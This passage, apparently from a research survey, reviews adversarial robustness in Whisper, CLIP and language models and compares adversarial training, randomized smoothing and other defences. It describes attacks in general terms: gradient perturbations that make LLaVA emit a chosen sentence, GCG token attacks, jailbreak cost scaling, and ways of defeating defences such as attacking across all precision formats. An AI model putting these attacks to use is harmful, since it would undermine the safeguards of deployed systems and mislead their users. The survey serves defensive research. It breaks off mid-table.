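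Researchers outside OpenAI can now run this experiment. Ngo and colleagues published the weights, code and data for OLMoASR, their open counterpart to Whisper. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, built a series of multilingual recognisers with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, trained on up to 360,000 hours of public speech in 150 languages. They designed the series to study the effects of data, model size and computation separately, and planned to release the trained models.

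The experiment would have to vary quantity and variety separately. One set of models could train on random samples of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million hours. Another set could train on 10,000 hours drawn from either a few sources or thousands. Every model would need the same architecture, vocabulary and loss. Researchers would also have to choose between giving every model the same number of training steps, which makes models with less data repeat it more often, and stopping each model when it no longer improves. Several training runs per condition would show how much the results vary by chance, which the noise-augmentation study couldn't measure.

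The attacks should cover several SNRs, including levels faint enough to leave some words intact, with random noise at the same levels as a control. Counting insertions separately would keep a few long invented transcripts from dominating the averages. The test also needs many clips, since Prescott and colleagues used 1,000 and still had a margin of error of about 5 points for Whisper under attack, as large as the improvement in the Polish experiment. Using the same clips for every model would reduce that uncertainty.

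The attacks would take fairly little compute, far less than training the models. Olivier and Raj needed two minutes per clip for Whisper medium. At that rate, attacking 1,000 clips at one SNR would take about 33 hours on a single graphics processor.

Researchers could start with OpenAI's released models. The original large model and large-v2 differ only in how OpenAI trained them on the same data. Large-v2 and large-v3 have the same number of parameters but very different training data. OpenAI lists only two differences in their architecture, large-v3's finer spectrogram and its extra language token for Cantonese. Attacking all three models on the same clips would give a closer comparison than medium and turbo do, although large-v3 might have inherited weaknesses from large-v2 by training on transcripts that large-v2 generated.

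If training on more web audio reduced errors under faint attacks about as fast as errors in pub noise, that would mean more data improves adversarial robustness, and something else about Whisper must have cancelled the benefit in the comparison with the audiobook model. If it sharply reduced errors in pub noise but hardly changed errors under attack, the data itself would be responsible for the gap between Whisper's two kinds of robustness.

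## What image and language models show about scale and adversarial robustness

Image researchers have run some of the experiments that are still missing for speech. The closest parallel to Whisper is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, and its training makes the vectors for an image and its own caption point in similar directions. To classify a photo $x$, researchers write a description $t_k$ of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and pick the one whose vector is closest in direction:

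$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big)$$

Like Whisper, CLIP can therefore work zero-shot.

### Why CLIP copes with unfamiliar images

Models trained on ImageNet usually lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photos collected to resemble the original test set. CLIP loses about 6. Like Whisper, it has high effective robustness.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested several possible causes of CLIP's robustness. To find out whether captions matter, they recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photos from Flickr. They then trained two versions of the same image encoder on those photos, one with the text and one with ordinary class labels. On most test sets, the two versions had about the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's.

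Another experiment compared two models trained on 15 million Flickr photos instead of ImageNet images. One learned from captions, as CLIP does. The other learned from the photos alone, then trained on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The caption-trained model scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on unfamiliar test sets, while the other scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Both had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. Captions therefore help mainly because they make it easy to assemble a varied training set.

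The number of images doesn't explain CLIP's effective robustness either. Fang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on a random sample of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. They attribute CLIP's advantage almost entirely to its more diverse training images. Their experiments didn't measure diversity itself, so strictly they show only that the source of the images matters. But the result agrees with Ngo and colleagues' finding that the same model did better on unfamiliar speech when trained on web audio than when trained on academic datasets.

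### CLIP under small perturbations

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked a large version of CLIP by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range, which is too little for people to see. CLIP's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 0.0% on ImageNet, and from 87.9% to 0.0% on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Training on varied data helped CLIP recognise a dog in a painting, but it gave no useful protection against an attack of this strength. A weaker attack would be needed to test whether CLIP is slightly more robust than an ordinary image model, because this one reduced its accuracy to zero.

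Adversarial training can make CLIP much more robust, but the standard version greatly reduces its zero-shot accuracy. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023) started with a smaller CLIP model that had 64.6% accuracy on clean images and 6.6% under attack. Standard adversarial training raised accuracy under attack only to 10.6% and cut clean accuracy to 18.5%. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences, this happens because training on class labels breaks the match between image and text vectors. Mao and colleagues' method, TeCoA, instead trains the encoder to keep each perturbed image's vector close to the text vector for its class. It achieved 56.0% accuracy on clean images and 38.2% under attack.

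Schlarmann and colleagues developed a method called FARE, which needs no labels. It keeps the vector of every perturbed image close to the one that the original CLIP encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, computes for the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x) = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

They fine-tuned CLIP with both methods in two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation of the original training. The table shows accuracy on clean images and on images attacked at 2/255.

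| Model (perturbation limit in fine-tuning) | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, attacked (%) | ImageNet-R, clean (%) | ImageNet-R, attacked (%) | Average of 13 zero-shot datasets, clean (%) | Average of 13 zero-shot datasets, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 43.6 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 46.1 | 85.5 | 56.5 | 67.0 | 43.1 |
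| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 60.6 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 52.4 | 80.2 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 45.9 |

A small amount of adversarial training thus produced adversarial robustness that training on 400 million varied images had not. It also reduced natural robustness somewhat. TeCoA at 4/255 left clean accuracy on ImageNet almost unchanged but lowered it on ImageNet-R by 13.6 points. Some of this drop may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet, which tends to reduce effective robustness even without adversarial training.

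The benefit carried over to LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP to process images. With the original encoder, attacks at 2/255 made LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as financial advice to sell stocks, for all 150 combinations of image and sentence tested. The attacks never succeeded with any of the four fine-tuned encoders. Each attack used 10,000 steps. A 500-step version was much less successful against the original encoder, so testing with only short attacks could easily have made LLaVA look safer than it was.

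More recent work applies adversarial training at web scale. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) adversarially trained CLIP models on DataComp-1B, which contains over a billion captioned web images. Training the largest model took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet with encoders first adversarially trained on web images and captions. The web-trained encoders kept strong zero-shot performance and were a better basis for robust chat models. Web data evidently helps adversarial robustness when the training itself is adversarial.

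Robustness to small perturbations doesn't guarantee natural robustness either. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on difficult natural images and found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models often did worse than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer model trained on captioned web images, was consistently more robust.

### How much data robust learning needs

In theory, learning to resist an attacker can take far more data than learning to classify clean inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple problem with two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$. Each input has $d$ numbers and comes from a Gaussian distribution centred on $y\theta$:

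$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert_2=\sqrt d, \qquad \sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. A typical entry of $\theta$ has size 1, so when $d$ is large, the noise in each number is much bigger than the signal.

One training example is still enough for 99% accuracy. The learner uses $w = yx$ as its weights and classifies a new input by the sign of $w\cdot x$. The signal contributes about $\theta\cdot\theta = d$ to this score. The noise contributions partly cancel and add up to about $\sigma^2\sqrt d = c^2 d$, which is much smaller.

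Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to $\varepsilon$. By moving every number in the harmful direction, the attacker lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. After one example each weight is mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so the attack removes about $\varepsilon\sigma d$, easily more than the signal. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. For the signal to survive, $\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt n$ has to stay below $d$, which gives, up to constants,

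$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \propto \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every method's classifier gets nearly half of attacked inputs wrong. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robust learning therefore needs roughly $\sqrt d$ times as much data as standard learning. If the data had as many dimensions as ten seconds of Whisper's audio, that factor would be about 400, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

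This result sets a minimum on the data any learner needs to become robust, but it doesn't imply that ordinary training on that much data produces a robust model. In the Gaussian problem, plain averaging does eventually become robust even though it isn't optimized for robustness, but only because the fragile part of its weights is estimation error, which more data removes. Real data also seems to contain the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which more examples would not remove.

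The minimum also depends on the kind of data. In a second problem, where every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, linear classifiers need many more examples to become robust. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two before classifying the input removes the need for extra data, so a suitable architecture can sometimes replace a large dataset.

Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training in their experiments on real images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photos, their model fitted the training images even under attack. On new images, it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and 47% with one. Its robustness carried over poorly to new images, as one would expect if robust learning needs more data.

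### Scaling up adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far more data and larger models can take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The dataset has only 50,000 training photos, so they generated up to hundreds of millions of artificial ones. To fit their trends, they trained models with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. For perfectly realistic artificial images, one of their fitted formulas for the loss is

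$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink with scale, but $E$ is loss that no amount of scale removes. Because the two terms add, more data can make up for a smaller model, within limits. Halving the model's size from the most efficient combination, and adding enough data to keep the loss the same, takes only about 10% more computation. With realistic images, the best use of extra computation is to increase model size and data at about the same rate. Less realistic images raise $E$.

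Bartoldson and colleagues' best model had 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 73.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The previous record under AutoAttack was about 71%. The fitted trend levels off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. That is up to a billion times as much computation as their own model, which needed more than $10^{21}$ operations. The estimate extrapolates very far, but even if it is wrong by a large factor, scale alone would be impractical.

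People may not do much better than 90% on these images. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 perturbed images that had fooled the model. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. Without those images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%. The perturbations were computed against the model, so the human figures don't measure how people would do against attacks optimised for them. Still, part of the model's apparent shortfall comes from a perturbation limit large enough to change what a picture shows.

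The highest robust accuracies now come from a defence that doesn't rely on extra scale. In *CLIPure*, Zhang et al. adjust the vector that CLIP computes for an image before classifying it. This gives 91.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on ImageNet, with no further training and 14% more computation per image. The CIFAR-10 figure is above the predicted ceiling of about 90%, but doesn't contradict it, because that ceiling partly reflects images altered to fool an adversarially trained model, which are more likely to confuse people as well. Attacks on ordinary CLIP probably leave the object easy to recognise. A defence applied at test time is also harder to evaluate, because an attack that handles the adjustment step badly will miss perturbations that would work.

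### Larger language models

Attacks on language models usually change text instead of adding faint noise, so the comparison with Whisper is looser. But language model families include models of very different sizes with similar training, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each of ten Pythia models to classify text, for example as spam or not. The models had 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same text. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of the text, using gradients to choose tokens that make the model give the wrong answer.

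Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. When the models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Results were also mixed for Qwen2.5, a newer family pretrained on about 60 times as much text.

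Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, but more computation in total. They also resisted slightly different attacks better. When the attacker inserted the adversarial tokens near the end of the text, rather than at the very end as in training, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept much less. No model reliably resisted the attack when the tokens came at the start.

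Attackers also gain from scale. Success rates rose smoothly as Howe and colleagues spent more computation on each attack, whether or not the model had a defence. To compare the two sides, they measured how much computation $C_{\text{attack}}$ an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent $C_{\text{defence}}$ on adversarial training. Roughly,

$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s}, \qquad s<1$$

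At every model size tested, an attacker could keep up with a defender who doubled its compute without doubling its own. But as models grew, the attacker needed more compute relative to the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that very large adversarially trained models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

Later work also finds that the benefit of model size depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation needed to make chat models comply with harmful requests. It tested safety-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and even with that training, the benefits of size differed between two attacks, GCG and JailBroken.

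### The case for scale and the case against it

The strongest argument for scale is based on larger models and larger adversarial training runs. A robust model's output must change slowly as its input changes, and the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describe theoretical results in which this requires more parameters. In practice, larger Whisper models resist attack better, and larger language models need fewer examples to learn a defence. Web-scale adversarial training preserves much of CLIP's versatility, and Nafez and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning also makes speech recognisers more robust. On this view, ordinary training already provides the necessary capacity and varied data, and robustness only requires a training objective that uses them.

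The evidence against scale as a source of adversarial robustness is strongest for ordinary training data. CLIP is among the clearest successes of training on varied web data, yet an invisible perturbation reduces its accuracy to zero. Adversarial training at scale does improve robustness, but the gains require a lot of compute and can disappear when the attacker changes method.

One large comparison seems to show that ordinary data does help. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data went with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. But the models with more data also tended to be larger. When they fitted both factors together, they got

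$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10} D - 12.53\log_{10} N$$

where $D$ is again the number of training images and $N$ the number of parameters. With model size held constant, ten times as much data lowers the rate by only about half a point, while a model ten times as large lowers it by 12.5.

These "attacks" were masks drawn over the picture, colour changes, ordinary corruptions and artistic renditions, none of them computed with gradients. The study is therefore better evidence about natural robustness than about worst-case perturbations. The formula may understate the value of data because it combines very different kinds of model. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more images almost always did better.

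That last comparison could be repeated with gradient-based attacks. The models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested include two large CLIP models from the MetaCLIP project with the same number of parameters, one trained on 400 million images and the other on 2.5 billion. Researchers could attack both with perturbations well below 2/255, small enough to leave some answers correct. If the model trained on more images kept clearly more of its accuracy, that would be the first good evidence here that ordinary web data improves adversarial robustness.

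## Methods that do give adversarial robustness, and what they cost

Tolerance of random noise reduces the accuracy a model loses under a defence called randomized smoothing, though it doesn't stop an attacker by itself. In randomized smoothing, the defender adds fresh Gaussian noise to every recording before the model transcribes it. If this noise is much louder than the attacker's perturbation, the noisy versions of the attacked and original recordings are statistically almost the same, so the model should transcribe both about equally well.

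Olivier and Raj tried this on Whisper base. In the table, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each audio sample.

| Smoothing noise | No attack: WER (%) | PGD at 40 dB: WER (%) | PGD at 35 dB: WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| $\sigma = 0.02$ | 9.6 | 21.4 | 35.6 |
| $\sigma = 0.03$ | 18.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 |

With $\sigma = 0.02$, the WER under the louder attack fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but the WER on clean speech nearly tripled. Increasing the noise to 0.03 made all three scores worse. The attack at 35 dB added 18.7 points to the WER instead of 26.0, but the extra errors caused by the louder noise outweighed this improvement.

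If speech has an average amplitude of 0.1 on a scale where the maximum is 1, adding noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ gives an SNR of 14 dB. The noise is an obvious hiss, with about eleven times the amplitude of a perturbation at 35 dB SNR.

The results may overstate the protection. The noise changes on every pass, so the gradient changes too, and an ordinary PGD search can fail for that reason alone. Olivier and Raj dealt with this by averaging the gradient over 16 passes at each step in their earlier work on other recognisers, *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021). Their account of the Whisper test doesn't mention such averaging.

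### Why noise tolerance lowers the cost

A smoothed recogniser receives all its input with Gaussian noise added, so the accuracy it loses on clean speech depends on how well the model handles that noise. The 2021 results on LibriSpeech recordings, none of which contains an attack, show how much this loss can vary.

| Recogniser | No noise: WER (%) | $\sigma = 0.01$: WER (%) | $\sigma = 0.02$: WER (%) |
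|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, a CTC model | 9.7 | 27 | 63 |
| DeepSpeech2, fine-tuned on noisy speech | | 11 | 16 |
| DeepSpeech2, fine-tuned, with voting | | 9 | 12 |
| Transformer | 5.7 | 12 | 35 |
| Transformer with a noise filter | | 9.1 | 19 |
| Transformer with a noise filter and voting | | 8.1 | 15 |

Voting here means transcribing 16 noisy copies of each recording and combining the results. Image classifiers can take the most common answer, but 100 noisy copies of a sentence usually give 100 different transcripts, so Olivier and Raj used ROVER, an older method for combining recognisers, which aligns the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. Voting takes 16 times as much computation as transcribing the recording once. Targeted attacks on their best defended model needed perturbations ten times as large to produce even part of the chosen sentence.

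At a noise level of $\sigma = 0.02$, Whisper base has a WER of 9.6%, apparently without fine-tuning, filtering or voting, compared with 35% for the unmodified transformer and 63% for DeepSpeech2. The test clips may not be identical, but the gap is large. Whisper's robustness to natural noise therefore helps somewhat against attackers, because a defender can add noise that would ruin another recogniser's transcripts.

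Larger Whisper models should lose even less accuracy with smoothing. In white noise as loud as the speech, Whisper large has a WER of 32.6%, compared with 77.9% for base. Olivier and Raj suggested that larger models might improve the defence, but they applied smoothing only to the base model.

### What a guarantee covers

For a classifier, smoothing can come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the classifier gives the same answer for a proportion $p$ of noisy copies of a recording, with $p$ above one half. If the defender always reports the most common answer, no perturbation smaller than

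$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. Here $R$ is a limit on $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, the overall amplitude of the perturbation. Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat boundary gives the same number, with $1-p$ as the error rate in noise. With smoothing, the boundary can have any shape, because the random noise is now part of the classifier.

These guarantees cover only very faint perturbations. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) smoothed a classifier of one-second spoken keywords. With smoothing noise of $\sigma = 0.02$, an SNR of about 34 dB in their normalised audio, the classifier was right with a non-zero guarantee on 92.1% of clips. The median guarantee covered perturbations at an SNR of 66 dB or higher. A perturbation at 40 dB, the level of Olivier and Raj's fainter attack on Whisper,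 has about twenty times the amplitude of one at 66 dB.

The number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be guaranteed. Park and colleagues used 10,000 copies per clip, and their median radius of $3.2\sigma$ is the largest that number can support, so all copies of the typical clip must have received the same label. Using a million copies would increase the radius by only about 36%, even if they all received the same label.

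Longer recordings make things worse. The SNR of the faintest guaranteed perturbation is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{guaranteed}} = \mathrm{SNR}_{\text{noise}} + 20\log_{10}\frac{\sqrt d}{\Phi^{-1}(p)}$$

where $d$ is the number of samples. For ten seconds of Whisper's audio and $\Phi^{-1}(p) = 3.2$, the last term is 42 dB. To guarantee an output against every perturbation at 40 dB, the defender would have to add noise slightly louder than the speech and still get the same output from all 10,000 copies. The protection measured on Whisper base at 35 and 40 dB is far outside what this theorem could prove.

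Transcripts add another difficulty, since no single transcript is likely to account for more than half of the noisy copies. The same mathematics does work for a yes-or-no statement about the transcript, such as "at most one word in ten is wrong". If the statement is true for a proportion $p$ of noisy copies of the original, then for the attacked recording it is true for at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

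If $p$ is 90% and the perturbation's overall amplitude equals $\sigma$, this comes to 61%.

A guarantee of this kind doesn't cover changes that alter the waveform a lot without sounding very different, and it applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. It also depends on where the defender adds the noise. Park and colleagues got higher certified accuracy on environmental sounds by adding noise to the spectrogram (68.4%) than by adding it to the waveform (65.5%), but the spectrogram guarantee doesn't correspond to a specific limit on the sound an attacker can add.

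### Training on attacks

Adversarial training chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimise the worst-case loss $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$, which is itself a maximum over perturbations. In practice, PGD approximates this maximum for each batch of training clips, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed clips. The perturbations must be recomputed as the weights change, which makes training several times slower.

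Nafez and colleagues tested this on four recognisers: two versions of Whisper, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and Meta's MMS. They fine-tuned each on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic, with perturbations at an SNR of 22 dB, and tested at 27 dB. As in their other experiments, they computed the attacks on the original public models. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, standard adversarial fine-tuning and a new method, TransferBreaker, which they published in October 2026. The table shows averages across the three languages.

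| Recogniser | Ordinary: clean WER (%) | Standard adversarial: clean WER (%) | TransferBreaker: clean WER (%) | Ordinary: attacked WER (%) | Standard adversarial: attacked WER (%) | TransferBreaker: attacked WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.6 | 19.0 | 17.8 | 93.4 | 48.4 | 27.5 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 15.7 | 17.5 | 16.9 | 83.4 | 43.4 | 26.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 18.3 | 24.0 | 22.4 | 100.4 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
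| MMS | 15.9 | 20.5 | 18.5 | 93.1 | 38.0 | 26.4 |
| All four | 16.4 | 20.3 | 18.9 | 92.6 | 42.8 | 27.8 |

Standard adversarial fine-tuning more than halves the errors under attack, and TransferBreaker removes about a third of the rest. Both make the models somewhat worse on clean speech, where TransferBreaker's WER is 2.5 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

None of this required much data, and the training objective evidently mattered far more than the number of hours. With about 2.5 hours of Finnish, expanded fourfold by ordinary augmentation, TransferBreaker lowered Whisper medium's WER under attack from 96.3% to 26.0%, while its clean WER rose from 15.8% to 17.6%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of unperturbed Polish speech left the WER under attack at about 82%.

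Computation is a bigger burden than data. On one consumer graphics processor, one training pass of Whisper medium over 30 hours of audio took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 hours with standard adversarial fine-tuning and 5.20 hours with TransferBreaker. Transcription with the fine-tuned model takes no longer than before.

### How TransferBreaker works

Standard adversarial fine-tuning is meant to protect the model against every small perturbation. An attacker who has only the public model can't search all of these effectively, so Nafez and colleagues focused on the perturbations such an attacker would find. They computed half of the training perturbations on a frozen copy of the public model.

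For the other half, they mixed gradients from the frozen model and the model in training. The first PGD steps mostly follow the frozen model's gradient, and by the last step the two gradients have equal weight. The resulting perturbations tend to work on both models and are the most likely to transfer from one to the other.

The full training loss is

$$L(f(x),y) + \lambda_1 L(f(x+\delta),y) + \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\,\lVert h(x+\delta) - h_0(x)\rVert_2^2$$

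where $f$ is the model in training, $h$ is its encoder's output, $h_0$ is the frozen encoder's output and $n$ is the number of values compared. The last term keeps the representation of an attacked clip close to the public model's representation of the clean one, much as FARE does for CLIP. Nafez and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 4$ and $\lambda_2 = 2.5$, so errors on perturbed speech count four times as much as errors on clean speech.

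Training only against perturbations from the public model gives a narrower defence than the full method. For Whisper medium in Polish, it lowered WER under attack to 22.4%, slightly better than the full method's 24.2%. But when the attacker had the defended model's weights, WER was 65.8%, compared with 57.5% for the full method.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Nafez and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about TransferBreaker and uses it to train a substitute for the private model. The attacker computes perturbations on the substitute, then uses them against the private model. The table shows Whisper medium's WER under this attack, again at 27 dB.

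| What the attacker has | Polish: WER (%) | Portuguese: WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The public model only | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| The defence method and other training data | 44.1 | 44.7 |
| The defence method and the same training data | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| The defended model's weights | 57.5 | 58.3 |

An attacker who knows how TransferBreaker works and trains on unrelated audiobooks roughly doubles the errors and nearly eliminates its advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning. Under this attack, the average WER across Polish and Portuguese and three recognisers is 43.1% for TransferBreaker and 45.0% for the standard method. When the attacker has the model weights, the two methods' WERs differ by at most 0.6 points in every comparison.

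The last row is the closest to the attacks on public Whisper models, where the attacker also has the weights. More than half the words are still wrong, and the figure could be higher, because Nafez and colleagues used only one attack for this test, a 50-step PGD. They tested attacks carried over from the public model more thoroughly, using seven other methods, including PGD with 1,000 steps. None raised Whisper medium's WER by more than four points beyond the original result.

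Cleaning the audio before transcription worked much less well. On Portuguese, adding a standard speech denoiser to the ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper medium lowered the WER under attack only from 83.6% to 62.5%. A generative model that reconstructs clean speech lowered it to 54.4%, but raised the WER on clean audio from 12.5% to 29.4%. The attacker did not try to get around either defense, and one who did could probably cause more errors.

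### Protecting an encoder before its task is known

Adversarial fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new task, so Mousavi and colleagues looked for a way to do most of it only once. Developers often leave a self-supervised encoder unchanged and train a small classifier on a weighted mixture of its layers. The weights depend on the task, so a general defence has to protect every layer.

Let $d_\ell$ be the distance between layer $\ell$'s output for the clean and attacked versions of a clip, scaled so that layers are comparable. Mousavi and colleagues computed perturbations that maximise

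$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} e^{\beta d_\ell}\Big]$$

and trained the encoder to reduce it, where $N$ is the number of layers. With a large $\beta$, this is close to the largest $d_\ell$, so the training concentrates on the layer that moves most. A separate penalty keeps the encoder's output for clean speech close to the original. The training used 100 hours of speech without transcripts.

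In a second stage, they trained only the final classifier, on clean speech, to increase the margin between the correct answer and the other possible answers. In the results below for wav2vec 2.0 large, a clip counts as correct under attack only if the model gets it right under all four attacks they tried, each at 30 dB.

| Task | Original, clean: accuracy (%) | Original, attacked: accuracy (%) | Defended, clean: accuracy (%) | Defended, attacked: accuracy (%) |
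|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising keywords | 95.2 | 5.5 | 92.3 | 67.4 |
| Recognising what a command asks for | 94.1 | 2.7 | 91.6 | 66.7 |
| Identifying the speaker | 87.6 | 0.5 | 83.6 | 37.7 |
| Recognising emotion | 67.5 | 0.8 | 64.0 | 29.6 |

Across these tasks and three encoders, accuracy under attack rose by an average of 50.4 points and clean accuracy fell by 3.2. The first stage accounts for 46.4 points of the gain. On wav2vec 2.0, stabilising only the last layer gave about half the gain of stabilising every layer.

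Protecting the encoder took 18.9 hours on one GPU, and each new task took another 0.37 hours. Full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task, so protecting the encoder takes less total time for two or more tasks. Full adversarial training was more robust, though, with an average accuracy under attack of 63.0% on wav2vec 2.0, compared with 50.4% for the protected encoder.

Mousavi and colleagues did not test Whisper or any transcription task. Their tasks each need one decision per clip, while a transcript needs dozens, and a mistake in one can affect the next. Whisper's decoder also reads only the encoder's last layer, so stabilising all the layers might help Whisper less. The method is promising for Whisper's encoder, but these results can't be used to estimate its effect on WER.

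### Changing the numerical precision

Another defence, which needs much less computation, changes how the computer rounds numbers. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) ran recognisers in a number format chosen at random from one 32-bit and two 16-bit formats. A perturbation tuned in one format may fail in another. Against a Whisper model trained in 32-bit format, a targeted attack produced the exact chosen sentence every time in that format, but only 56% of the time when the format was random. The WER on clean speech stayed at 2.0%.

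The protection works only if the attacker hasn't prepared for it. In tests on German CTC models, Pizarro and colleagues optimised each perturbation for all three formats at once, and the attack always succeeded. The perturbations were only about 1 to 2.4 dB louder than those made for a single format.

### Does adversarial training help with ordinary noise?

Before anyone attacked Whisper, speech researchers had used adversarial perturbations to make recognisers better in ordinary noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) used one gradient step per batch to move every value in the audio features up or down by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raised the loss, and trained on the result. Their recogniser was an older type, in which a neural network labels short frames and a separate system assembles the words.

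On Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with added noise and different microphones, the average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. It fell most on recordings with both noise and an unfamiliar microphone, from 18.11% to 14.75%, but rose from 3.21% to 3.51% on clean recordings from the familiar microphone. WER also fell on real recordings from buses, cafés and streets, from 30.55% to 28.82%.

As a control, Sun and colleagues replaced the adversarial changes with random ones, moving each feature up or down by the same amount. The model in this experiment also learned from a second model trained on clean speech. Random changes lowered the average WER from 9.70% to 9.48%, while adversarial changes lowered it to 8.50%, so extra training copies alone explain little of the benefit. The researchers did not test the trained models against attacks.

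*Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas et al., 2020) measured both kinds of robustness on TED talks. Without a language model, the best adversarially trained model had a WER of 56.8% under a one-step attack, compared with 89.9% for the baseline. In white noise at 5 dB, the difference was much smaller, 65.0% compared with 68.3%. The baseline also had a different design and more than three times as many parameters, so some of the difference may not be due to adversarial training.

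Nafez and colleagues provide the only such comparison here that includes Whisper. They tested fine-tuned Polish models on crowd chatter at an SNR of 15 dB and on audio compressed with an old mobile-phone codec.

| Model and fine-tuning | Clean: WER (%) | Chatter: WER (%) | Phone codec: WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium, ordinary | 9.6 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
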